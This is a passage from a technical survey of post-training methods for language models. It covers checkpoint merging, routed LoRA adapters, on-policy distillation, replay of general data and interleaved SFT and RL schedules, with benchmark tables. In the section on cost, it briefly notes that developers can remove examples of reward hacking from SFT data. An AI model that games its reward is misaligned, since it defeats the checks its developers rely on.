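where λ_k sets how much of each checkpoint's change to keep. Wang and colleagues set λ_k to 1/4 for each of the four stages. The merged model did better than the final model on mathematics and search but lost 10 points on IF-Eval and more than half of the retail score.

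Averaging the four checkpoints with equal weights favoured the earlier stages, because each checkpoint also contains the changes from every stage before it. The average therefore keeps the whole mathematics change, three quarters of the search change, half of the e-commerce change and a quarter of the instruction change. This may explain why the merge weakened the later skills, though AIME recovered only to 14.8 percent even with the full mathematics change.

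The merging scores are uncertain. An appendix to ACLArena lists what appears to be the same equal-weight merge with a search score of 10.3 percent instead of 39.0 percent. Giving one checkpoint most of the weight there mainly shifted the losses to other benchmarks. For example, with 60 percent of the weight on the instruction checkpoint, IF-Eval reached 79.5 percent but AIME fell to 0.8 percent.

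Training specialists separately from the same model avoids the overlap between stages, as in Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, which merged two of them. But averaging four specialists still shrinks each one's change to a quarter of its size. Setting every merging coefficient λ_k to 1 keeps the changes at full size but moves the model further from its starting point. If the four changes are equally large and at right angles to one another, their sum is twice as long as any one of them. ACLArena found that the changes from RL in the four domains were almost exactly at right angles, so they would hardly cancel one another when added, but the skills might still not work together.

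### Routed adapters

The last method, adapters, avoids choosing a single set of weights for every domain. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a frozen model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter has 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many.

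Wang and colleagues first consolidated the four domains by SFT, froze the result and used RL to train one adapter for each domain. The weights in domain k are then

θ_k = θ_shared + Δθ_k

where Δθ_k comes from that domain's adapter. When the model runs, a router picks an adapter from the system instructions and the available tools. Training one adapter cannot overwrite another, because each has its own weights.

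The result came within 1.3 points of the separate specialists on three of the four tests, and within 5 points on AIME. But only this method received additional RL in every domain after consolidation, which gave it an advantage over the others. ACLArena doesn't apply the same RL to the shared weights, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from keeping the adapters separate.

Routing suits products in which the context identifies the task, such as a customer-service agent with a fixed set of tools. Wang and colleagues have not tested it on conversations that change domain partway through, or on tasks that need the skills of two specialist adapters at once. The underlying SFT model had also lost instruction-following ability, which the adapter had to restore, so the system could follow instructions poorly if a prompt went to the wrong adapter.

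### Skills outside the distillation data

A student can match its teachers on the distilled domains and still lose other skills. In November 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used RL to train specialists from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets, then distilled them, singly or together, into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. They counted two easier tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, as in distribution and three competition tests (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) as out of distribution.

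| Training | Average change on the competition tests, in points |
|---|---|
| RL on one dataset | −11.4 |
| Distillation from one RL specialist | −8.6 |
| RL on several datasets together | −15.7 |
| Distillation from several RL specialists | −11.2 |
| Distillation from the larger Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

Across these settings, the students reached 96 to 103 percent of their teachers' scores in distribution but scored 2 to 16 percent below the original Qwen3-8B on the competition tests. RL itself lowered these scores more, so distilling from RL specialists reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. Even using Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student at most of these tests, did not fully prevent the loss.

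The way the team grouped the tests probably exaggerates the losses. A test counted as in distribution only if all three RL specialists kept more than 97 percent of the original score, so every out-of-distribution test is one on which at least one specialist fell short of that. A smaller experiment avoids this by fixing the groups in advance. The team pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then trained a copy of it with RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations. A student distilled from this copy gained 93 to 96 percent as much as the copy had on problems of 11 to 14 operations, but only 76 to 86 percent as much on problems of 15 to 17.

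Broader prompts and a stronger teacher together removed the loss. When the team replaced a tenth of the GSM8K prompts with problems from OpenR1, a more varied mathematics collection, and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat the original Qwen3-8B on all five tests. On AIME 2024 and 2025 it matched the teacher's pass@8. The earlier AIME results were averages over single attempts, so they are not directly comparable with these scores. The new prompts may also have added competition mathematics to the training distribution. Either way, distillation prompts should cover the skills the model needs to keep, including those that no RL phase trained.

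Separately distilled skills did not always combine. A student that learned programming from one teacher and long-document reading from another improved at both. But on questions about long pieces of code, it scored 44 percent, the same as the original model, while the teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such combinations, distilled students scored on average 24 percent below the best teacher, and models trained by RL on both skills together scored 26 percent below.

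RL can outperform distillation when the combined task is easy enough to learn. In an experiment with a tiny network and invented arithmetic operations, both methods trained the network only on the separate operations. On two unseen combinations, mixed RL reached 93 and 90 percent, while distillation from RL teachers reached 78 and 74 percent. A checker can reward a student for doing better than its teachers, whereas distillation trains it to match them.

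### Smaller updates and base-preserving replay

To explain why distillation forgets less than RL, Wang, Zhou and colleagues start from an ideal teacher, the best policy under KL-penalised RL. This teacher's log-probabilities equal the starting model's plus the reward divided by the penalty weight, minus a constant. The constant does not affect the average gradient, so the first distillation update points in the same direction as the RL update and differs only in length. The distillation update is shorter if the teacher signal is weak enough. Real teachers also differ from the starting model in style and format, and distillation copies those differences.

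In the mathematics experiments, distillation changed the weights 55 percent as much as RL did, at similar scores on the trained tasks. If forgetting grew with the square of the change, as the theory suggests for small updates, distillation would cause about 31 percent as much forgetting as RL, but the measured figure was 75 percent. The theory describes loss near the starting point, while the experiments measured accuracy after full training, so the two need not agree exactly. Even so, the size of the update seems to explain only part of the forgetting.

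Distillation from specialists doesn't train the student to preserve the original model's other abilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues addressed this with *base-preserving replay*, which adds prompts from other domains and uses the original model as the teacher for them. The advantages on these prompts start at zero, and training corrects the student only when it begins to drift from the original model. The method needs only the prompts and the original model's weights, without a reward or stored responses.

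The replay test used a student learning from a GSM8K specialist, with programming prompts for the replay. The student's average accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8 percent with plain distillation to 67.5 percent with replay, slightly above the original model's 65.8, while its GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Replay improved results on five of eight tests outside the training distribution. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since the AIME gain equals only two questions on a 30-question exam and the other three tests did not improve. It is surprising that programming prompts helped with competition mathematics. They may have preserved a general tendency to reason at length that training on school problems would otherwise have weakened.

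The team also tried to correct the student's weights after distillation. They rotated the student's weight changes to match the RL teacher's as closely as possible, treated the remaining mismatch as an unwanted component and subtracted 40 percent of it from the student's attention weights. This raised the student's AIME 2025 score to 65.0 percent without further training. Replay scored higher on this test and is easier to target at a particular skill, because developers can choose the prompts.

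### Cost, and when SFT is still the better choice

Distillation needs fewer responses than SFT or RL, but the teacher models must be available throughout training. In ACLArena, distillation converged within 100 steps of 256 responses, about 26,000 in all, whereas SFT ran for 1,000 steps and drew from a pool of 559,000 trajectories. In the mathematics runs of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, each distillation step used 16 responses and each RL step used 512.

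At large scale, the main difficulty is handling the teachers' outputs. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and a teacher's scores for all of them at every position take about 26 gigabytes per small batch. Upstage instead sends the teacher's final hidden state, which is 48 times smaller, and reconstructs the scores a piece at a time. It keeps one teacher at a time on the accelerators, stores copies of all twelve teachers in ordinary memory, and groups responses by teacher to reduce swapping. DeepSeek uses a similar design. If each response goes to only one teacher, adding teachers increases storage but hardly increases computation.

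SFT is much simpler to run than distillation. The student doesn't need the same vocabulary as the teacher, or access to the teacher's weights or token probabilities. The teachers generate their trajectories once, and developers can inspect the text, remove examples of reward hacking and use the same dataset for several students. Distillation offers less control, because the teacher's probabilities pass its shortcuts and habits to the student even when every prompt is harmless.

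SFT is also the better first step when the student cannot yet produce the behaviour, because reverse KL provides little training signal on responses that the student almost never samples. When Wang and colleagues applied RL to search without SFT first, format errors and cut-off responses increased, and distillation into an unprepared student could have the same problem. A freshly pre-trained model therefore usually needs SFT before it can benefit from distillation. The consolidation steps in DeepSeek-R1 and Step 3.5 Flash started from models of this kind, which had not been through any SFT.

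Distillation has the clearest advantage when a model can already perform all the tasks but has become worse at some of them, and earlier checkpoints that did better are still available. A developer without the infrastructure to run teacher models during training can get closer to distillation by sampling SFT data from those checkpoints, using a low learning rate, and testing every skill afterwards, including those the data was meant to preserve.

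## Mixing in general instructions and earlier data

RL trajectories from one domain do not maintain skills in others, so developers add general data to the SFT phase, such as everyday instructions, examples from earlier post-training or ordinary text. This data trains the skills that the new trajectories do not exercise.

### The mixed loss

The combined loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_new + λ · L_general

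where L_new is the average of −log p over the tokens of the new trajectories, L_general is the same average over the general data, and λ is the mixing weight.

The λ needed to preserve an old skill depends on whether that skill conflicts with the new one. Let d be the distance the weights have moved in a direction that matters for the old skill, and let the general loss grow as d²/2. If the new task doesn't depend on d, training changes d only incidentally, and any λ above zero eventually returns it to zero. If the new task works best at d = 1 and its loss grows as (d − 1)²/2, the mixed loss is lowest at d = 1 − λ. A weight of 1 percent then prevents only 1 percent of the drift, and a larger weight preserves more of the old skill but makes the new one worse.

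### Counting by examples or by tokens

Training software often averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which makes λ the general data's share of the tokens, not of the examples. If a batch contains four reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each and four general responses of 200 tokens each, general data make up half of the examples but only 2.4 percent of the tokens (800 of 32,800). A developer can raise λ to 20 percent by multiplying the loss on general tokens by 10 or by using 40 general responses instead of four. Averaging the loss within each response first would set λ to 50 percent, but each reasoning token would then have one fortieth the weight of a general token.

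In Microsoft AI's consolidation set, the average reasoning sample is roughly 25 times as long as the average general one, so the lengths in this example are not extreme.

Token share is only a rough guide to influence on training, because the gradient at a token shrinks as the model's probability for it approaches 1. Wang and colleagues found that their mathematics checkpoint was uncertain (entropy of at least 0.5) at 4.8 percent of tokens in its own responses to AIME problems and 8.1 percent in its responses to instruction-following prompts. General responses may therefore carry more signal per token, but not nearly enough to offset a fortyfold difference in length.

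### From InstructGPT to current recipes

An influential early example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022. RL on human preferences had lowered the models' scores on some public language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI added γ · log π(x) to the RL objective, which is the model's log-probability of pretraining text x, weighted by γ and averaged over that text. This reduced the decline in scores more than a stronger KL penalty did, although some of the decline remained.

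InstructGPT used the earlier data during RL. Recipes that alternate RL and SFT usually add general data in the SFT phase, as DeepSeek did with R1's non-reasoning samples. They mostly use instructions with responses instead of raw text. *CapTrack* (2026), for example, describes adding about 30,000 general instruction examples from public datasets when training a model on a specialised domain.

### Original data, regenerated responses and pretraining text

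General data can come from the model's original post-training set, but few developers publish theirs. The responses in that set may also be worse than what the model writes after RL, and SFT on them would then undo progress. A second option is to have the model answer general prompts before fine-tuning begins, then train it on those answers. Pretraining text, a third option, covers more subjects than either but contains few examples of an assistant following instructions.

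Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared two sources of pretraining-like text. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured old skills with three tests of science and general knowledge. Because Llama's pretraining data are not public, they used the open training data of another model, OLMo 3, as one source. The other was text that Llama generated when given only the marker that opens a document. Even after instruction tuning, this prompt produced text resembling pretraining data, such as the abstract of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the start of a Python program.

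With each source, the team tried the ordinary SFT loss and a KL loss that compares the model's predictions with those of a frozen copy. The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting with both sources. The SFT loss on OLMo text caused more forgetting than adding no text.

Suppose a word follows a phrase 80 percent of the time in the OLMo text, but the original Llama gives it a probability of 50 percent. The SFT loss pushes the probability towards 80 percent even if the model has forgotten nothing. The KL loss is at its minimum at 50 percent, so it has an effect only when the model's prediction moves away from that value. In text that Llama generates, the word appears 50 percent of the time, so the two losses have the same gradient on average. The SFT gradient is noisier, however, because it is computed with each sampled word as the only right answer.

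This noise may explain a result in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), where fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own responses to a broad set of chat prompts made instruction following worse at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines' explanation is much the same as the one suggested earlier for Self-SFT, that fixed responses become off-policy once the first updates change the model. Training on regenerated responses with the SFT loss can therefore do harm, though it can still reduce the forgetting caused by other data.

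A model's own responses still seem to work better than the alternatives. Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-8B's own responses preserved its chat skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) approximately reconstructs a model's original SFT data and mixes it with medical examples. This gave a higher average score on general tests than mixing in public instruction datasets.

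Adding variety to the training data is not enough to preserve old skills. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) describes SFT on an equal mix of reasoning and direct answers, for jigsaw puzzles and for mathematics. This preserved old skills far less well than SFT on trajectories from GRPO, even though those trajectories all had the same format.

### Changing the share of general data

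Thinking Machines also varied the share of general data when it trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with the model's own chat responses. It then tested the model on a new skill, answering questions about the company, and an old one, following instructions.

| Training data | Company questions | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
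| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |

Mixing in chat data prevented 34 of the 40 points of forgetting on IF-Eval but reduced the gain on company questions by 7 of 25 points. The model learned more when documents made up a larger share of the mixture, but no mixture preserved the original IF-Eval score. Distilling from the original model afterwards raised IF-Eval to 83 percent and the score on company questions to 41 percent, so in this case adding a separate repair step worked better than the mixture alone.

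A much smaller share was enough in Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, with 0 to 5 percent of pretraining text mixed in, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text. In their fitted formula, the part of this rise that depends on model size and data is proportional to

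1 / ((1 + B · p) · N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, p is the share of pretraining text, and B and α depend on the new domain. Mixing in a share p thus reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + B · p times larger. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so a share of 1 percent has the effect of a model 6.4 times larger and cuts this part of the forgetting by 75 percent. A share of 5 percent cuts it by 92 percent. For Wikipedia, 1 percent cuts it by about half.

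The results are compatible because they concern different skills. Bethune and colleagues tested whether a pre-trained model could still predict general text, while Thinking Machines measured whether a model still followed instructions about format or length. A model may still predict text well after it stops following such instructions. Training on raw documents also interferes more directly with how an assistant responds.

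General data can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models of 150 million parameters on small sets of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing in the best share of general web text helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, adding general instructions improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percent over a baseline of 32.9 percent. They suggest that general data reduce overfitting to a small dataset and instability at the start of fine-tuning. The benefit was largest when the target material was rare in pretraining. RL trajectories are usually plentiful and familiar to the model, so SFT after RL may benefit less.

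### Jupiter-N combines original and regenerated data

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a model that the British company Locai Labs fine-tuned from NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. The company aimed to improve the model's use of a computer terminal, support for Welsh and knowledge of British culture. NVIDIA publishes Nemotron's post-training data, so Drayson could combine original examples with responses that Nemotron regenerated.

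| Part of the mixture | Samples | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal trajectories | 30,000 | 26% | 84% |
| Welsh translation and chat | 57,500 | 49% | 6% |
| Model identity and British culture | 3,400 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Original instruction data | 15,000 | 13% | 7% |
| Regenerated chat and reasoning | 10,300 | 9% | 2% |

The last two rows are the samples that Drayson counts as on-policy. Together they make up 22 percent of the samples but less than 10 percent of the tokens. These token shares may not match what the model trained on, because training used sequences of 2,048 tokens, while the average terminal trajectory has about 20,000. If the software cut long examples off at the limit, the terminal share was closer to 40 percent. The loss also covered only the assistant's tokens, which excludes the terminal's output.

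The terminal data were likely to be disruptive, because Drayson chose the 30,000 of 226,000 trajectories whose tasks left Nemotron most uncertain about how to begin. Yet the finished model kept its old skills. With reasoning on, its IFEval score stayed at 90.2 percent, and its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K went from 93.6 to 94.0. Its scores also rose on Terminal Bench 2, from 43.6 to 52.7 percent (five more tasks out of 55), and on a Welsh knowledge test, from 56.0 to 61.3.

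Drayson did not train the large model without replay, so the mixture may not deserve all the credit. Training also used a small LoRA adapter, a low learning rate and a single epoch, all of which limit how far a model can move. Trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model come closer to an ablation, although Drayson changed other settings between runs:

| 4-billion-parameter model | IFEval | GSM8K |
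|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| New data without replay | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| New data with regenerated responses | 88.2% | 81.1% |

Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in mathematics. This is consistent with the replay data, whose prompts came from a collection of chats and instructions.

### Intern-Med and a separate recovery stage

General data can also be used in a separate stage. *Intern-Med* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that Shanghai AI Laboratory released in November 2026. Its developers trained specialist models for medical knowledge, reasoning and safety, then combined them by on-policy distillation that included some general prompts. In a short final stage, they trained the combined model on general and mathematical data to restore whatever the distillation had damaged.

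Intern-Med scored 62.4 on MedBench, a broad medical benchmark, up from 56.4 for the model it started from, and averaged 84.1 percent on six other medical tests, up from 71.3 percent. Its developers describe its general and mathematical scores, such as 89.3 percent on GSM8K and 60.6 percent on MATH, as comparable to the original model's. But they give no scores from just before the recovery stage, so it is unclear whether consolidation had caused a loss or whether the recovery stage repaired it. They also don't report how much data the recovery stage used.

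A separate stage lets developers measure the damage before they choose data to repair it. However, training on general data alone in that stage could erode the medical skills the model has just learned.

### Pooled and balanced sampling

When the mixture covers several domains, developers must also decide how often to sample each one. Wang and colleagues tested two methods in ACLArena, using the trajectories from their four specialists. Pooled sampling draws at random from the whole collection, where only 3.5 percent of the trajectories come from e-commerce and 40 percent come from instruction following. Balanced sampling gives each domain 25 percent, so e-commerce trajectories are sampled about seven times as often.

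| SFT starts from | Sampling | τ³-Retail | IF-Eval | Mean of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sequential model | Pooled | 25.0 | 54.0 | 43.3 |
| Final sequential model | Balanced | 22.3 | 53.8 | 42.3 |
| Base model | Pooled | 5.9 | 61.6 | 37.5 |
| Base model | Balanced | 10.1 | 57.3 | 40.7 |

Wang and colleagues prefer balanced sampling, which they found more stable and faster at reducing the loss. Its average score is higher than that of pooled sampling only when SFT starts from the base model. Most of that advantage comes from one small customer-service test on which results vary widely between runs. Without that test, the advantage shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.9. On the four tests that match the training domains, pooled sampling has a slightly higher average from either starting point.

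The starting weights affected the retail score far more than the sampling method did, and neither sampling method prevented the sequential model's large drop on IF-Eval.

### When mixing fails

General data can contradict the behaviour that RL has taught. Suppose RL has trained a model to reason before it answers, but 30 percent of the SFT examples for similar prompts give the answer directly. The SFT loss is lowest when the model also answers directly 30 percent of the time. Jupiter-N avoids this conflict because Nemotron has a switch for reasoning, and the training data include examples with it on and off. For a model without such a switch, developers can have the RL-trained model rewrite the old answers. The rewritten answers would also reproduce any damage from RL, so the responses for each skill should come from the checkpoint that performs it best.

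The mix can also omit a skill that nobody thought to list, as happened with mathematics in the small Jupiter-N trials. Base-preserving replay has the same weakness because it also depends on which prompts are chosen. Generating text from a bare opening marker needs no list, but when Marek and colleagues tested it on an instruction-tuned model, they used only multiple-choice questions. It may do little to preserve refusals, tool calls or long conversations, which are rare in the text it produces.

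Too much general data can also leave the new task with too little weight, particularly in a small model with little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models mostly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. In related runs, strong regularisation kept such heavily trained models from reaching the target loss. Some small models in practical use have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, although it is uncertain how far results from such tiny models apply to them.

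### Choosing a ratio

The shares of 1, 22 and 30 percent in these studies cannot be compared directly. The 1 percent is pretraining text used in fine-tuning small base models, the 22 percent is a share of samples in a mixture dominated by long trajectories, and the 30 percent is chat data mixed with company documents. To make such ratios comparable, developers would have to report the number of examples, the number of tokens counted in the loss, and any extra weighting.

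The best mixing ratio also depends on the learning rate. Marek and colleagues found that without replay, a lower rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps, while with replay, the model could train quickly at a high rate and forget little. The best ratio at one learning rate may therefore include too little replay, or more than necessary, at another. Model size also matters. Drayson's small model lost some instruction-following ability in every trial with new data, while the large one, with a revised mixture, lost none.

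The evidence supports including some general data, preferably with responses from the model itself, and a KL loss where the software allows it. To set the amount, a developer can compare several values of λ, including zero, on the new skill and on a broad set of old ones. If the amount of new data stays fixed and a share ρ of the training steps uses general data, the run becomes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long, so a 20 percent share makes it 25 percent longer. None of these experiments compares different shares of general data when fine-tuning a model on its own RL trajectories, so the right share for that case is unknown. It may be small, since training on those trajectories changes the model less than training on company documents or a new programming language.

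## Switching every few steps or combining the two losses

In most of the rounds described so far, RL runs for hundreds of steps before SFT begins. During a long phase, the model can drift far from what the previous phase taught it. Shorter phases might correct the drift while it is still small, and the extreme case is to train on both losses in every update. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the scheduling and interleaving of SFT and RL among the open research questions.

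### Update rules, from a buffer to a single loss

ReLIFT, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, switches to SFT when the model has failed enough questions:

1. The model answers each question eight times, and GRPO updates it on the results.
2. If all eight answers are wrong, the question goes into a buffer with a verified solution from DeepSeek-R1.
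3. When the buffer holds 64 questions, the model takes one SFT step on them. The loss includes a small bonus for entropy, to keep the policy from narrowing.
4. RL resumes.

SFT steps become rarer as the model improves, because it fails fewer questions. MIFO, the method that freezes weights during SFT, uses a similar trigger for its SFT steps.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents ALRIGHT, a method that randomly selects the loss for each update. With probability λ, the model trains on human preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO), and otherwise it takes an SFT step. DPO uses fixed pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It is not RL in the sense used here, because the model generates no responses during training. A variant called MAXRIGHT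 instead trains on whichever loss is further above its own minimum after weighting.

Hybrid Post-Training, from Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, has a single loss:

L = α · L_RL + β · L_SFT

The weights depend on the model's eight attempts at each question. If all eight fail, α is 0 and β is 1. Otherwise α is 1 and β is 0. Each question therefore contributes only one of the losses, but a batch can contain both. This is in effect ReLIFT without waiting for the buffer to fill.

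CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, applies the same weight to the whole batch:

L = (1 − μ) · L_GRPO + μ · L_SFT

In this notation, SFT followed by RL means setting μ to 1 and then to 0. One version of CHORD lowers μ gradually, for example from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps. The other keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss at each token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the target token. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so demonstration tokens with a very low or very high probability have little effect on training. EAFT, by contrast, keeps most of the loss on an unlikely token if the model's probability is spread over many tokens.

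*UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) also merges SFT and RL into one process, and proves that this can keep the number of attempts RL needs from growing exponentially with the length of the problem. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. When an expert solution supplies the first five steps, it succeeds once in 32. Zhang and colleagues place UFT among the methods that use expert data to guide the model's own samples. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) use the same name for a different method, which combines SFT with preference training.

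### Why a long second phase can leave a gap

Fernando and colleagues evaluate training by a weighted sum of the two losses, λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT. They prove that for some datasets and any λ between 0 and 1, DPO followed by SFT leaves a gap between this sum and its minimum that does not vanish, however long the phases last. They also prove that with alternating updates, the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T for any datasets, where T is the number of updates.

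The proofs assume a softmax policy whose scores are linear in the trained weights, with fixed and bounded features, as if training changed only the last layer of the model. Both losses are then convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The first result also assumes that the two phases are equally long, and the second assumes a step size proportional to 1/√T. A full language model does not meet these conditions.

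To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a model has a single weight θ, an RL loss of θ² and an SFT loss of (θ − 1)². If the RL loss has weight λ and the SFT loss has weight 1 − λ, their weighted sum is lowest at θ = 1 − λ. A long SFT phase after RL ends at θ = 1 regardless of the value RL reached, and the weighted sum there is λ² above its minimum. With λ = 0.5, the minimum is at θ = 0.5 and the gap is 0.25.

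Now let the phases repeat, with each update moving θ a tenth of the way to the minimum of its own loss. Once the cycle settles, the values are:

| Updates per phase | θ after RL | θ after SFT | Gap after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.741 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.245 |

Short phases keep θ near the best compromise, and smaller steps would bring it closer, but even there each loss is about 0.25 instead of zero. A single RL phase followed by only six or seven SFT updates would also end near 0.5, so in this example the gap comes from running SFT too long, not from having separate phases. If the SFT data were the RL policy's own successes, the two minima would nearly coincide and the length of the phases would hardly matter.

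Fernando and colleagues also tested ALRIGHT on Llama-3-8B, using human preference pairs for DPO and GPT-4's answers to instructions for SFT. A GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the model's responses to the reference responses 86 to 88 percent of the time after alternating training, and 57 to 66 percent after sequential training. Differences on MMLU were small, from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.8. Computing both losses at every step gave win rates of 82 to 88 percent but took up to 58 percent more time.

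### How often SFT can interrupt RL

Ma and colleagues compared schedules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 31.4 percent on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro before training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 46.9% |
| SFT on 8,640 demonstrations, then RL | 50.8% |
| ReLIFT, with the same number of demonstrations | 52.6% |
| SFT steps at fixed intervals | 49.1% |
| SFT on questions the model sometimes solves | 45.5% |
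| SFT after every RL step | 23.8% |

The run that switched most often left the model worse than it started. That run also used far more demonstrations, including solutions to questions the model could already answer, so it gave SFT more weight as well as shortening the phases. The result therefore does not contradict the quadratic example.

Varying the buffer size separates these effects better. Reducing it from 64 questions to 32 roughly doubles the number of SFT steps without adding demonstrations, although each step also becomes noisier. After 400 training steps, the average score on the mathematics tests was 41.1 percent with the smaller buffer, compared with 49.0 percent with the larger one. When the buffer also accepted questions that the model had solved once or twice in eight tries, the average was only 40.3 percent with a buffer of 64 but 49.1 percent with a buffer of 256. Easier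 questions therefore did little harm as long as SFT steps stayed infrequent.

Lv and colleagues found a similar limit. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Hybrid Post-Training averaged 41.9 percent on six mathematics tests when it used SFT only for questions the model never solved. The average fell to 38.7 percent when it also used SFT for questions the model solved once in eight attempts.

With CHORD, Zhang and colleagues found that a constant μ without the token weights did worse than a declining one, and could do worse than RL alone. They suggest this is because the model has to satisfy two conflicting styles of reasoning throughout training. They also tried setting μ to a threshold minus the average reward, so that SFT would stop once the average reward reached the threshold. On a tool-use test, a threshold of 0.5 scored 78.1 percent, a threshold of 0.7 scored 75.6 percent, and RL alone scored 77.1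 percent.

### The case for separate phases

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reached the opposite conclusion after giving SFT much more data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and then ran RL. The combined methods they tested were Hybrid Post-Training, SRFT, LUFFY (which adds a teacher's solutions to the GRPO groups) and Prefix-RFT (in which the model completes a teacher's partial solution). They trained these on a subset of 37,000 problems because preliminary runs on the full set had converged to worse results.

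LUFFY, Prefix-RFT and RL alone quickly reached about 71.5 percent and levelled off. SFT alone rose slowly to 76.9 percent, and RL then raised the score to 78.1. Ding and colleagues estimate from the training curves that LUFFY would reach only 72.7 percent even with unlimited further training. SRFT was unstable, and Hybrid Post-Training scored below plain GRPO. But on the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hybrid Post-Training and LUFFY learned efficiently.

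Most of the advantage of SFT followed by RL came from the SFT stage, which used roughly 40 times as much compute as the combined methods needed to level off. The amount of data does not fully explain the advantage, since SFT on 1,000 selected solutions reached 24.2 percent on Llama3.2-3B, compared with 12.2 percent for Hybrid Post-Training. SFT on the full set reached 67.7 percent, and RL raised this to as much as 70.4 percent. The test set also favours steady performance on easy problems, since 61 percent of its questions come from GSM8K.

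A long SFT phase did not damage the other skills that Ding and colleagues measured. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 30 points on GPQA-Diamond science questions during SFT. Ding and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found damage because those studies started from instruction-tuned models, whereas their own models had only been pre-trained.

### Interleaving in vision-language models

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, tested several combinations of SFT and RL on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 34,000 questions for both steps. The interleaved run applied the SFT loss only to questions that the model never solved, because applying it to all of them let SFT dominate. A progressive run gave the model complete solutions to hard questions at first, then only the opening part, and finally no solution at all.

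| Training | Average of five tests | MMStar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 63.2 |
| SFT | 51.4 | 60.8 |
| RL | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4 | 60.9 |
| Interleaved | 53.6 | 64.3 |
| Progressive | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers plus long solutions | 54.0 | 62.7 |

Interleaving SFT and RL did better than SFT followed by RL, and avoided the latter's drop in score on MMStar, a general test of visual understanding. But no combination had a higher average score than RL alone.

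The last row comes closest to the consolidation step of a round. Its training data contained 230,000 correct answers from the RL-trained model and about 13,000 long solutions to questions that model never solved. The long solutions were only 5 percent of the examples, but the average response on MMStar grew from 187 tokens to 1,999, and accuracy fell 3.8 points below the RL model's. A small share of off-policy data can evidently change behaviour even on questions where such data was unnecessary.

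### Why the results differ

The next table gives average scores in percent. They are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ.

| Study | Starting model | RL alone | SFT, then RL | Interleaved or combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.9 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.1 | 46.5 | 52.7 |
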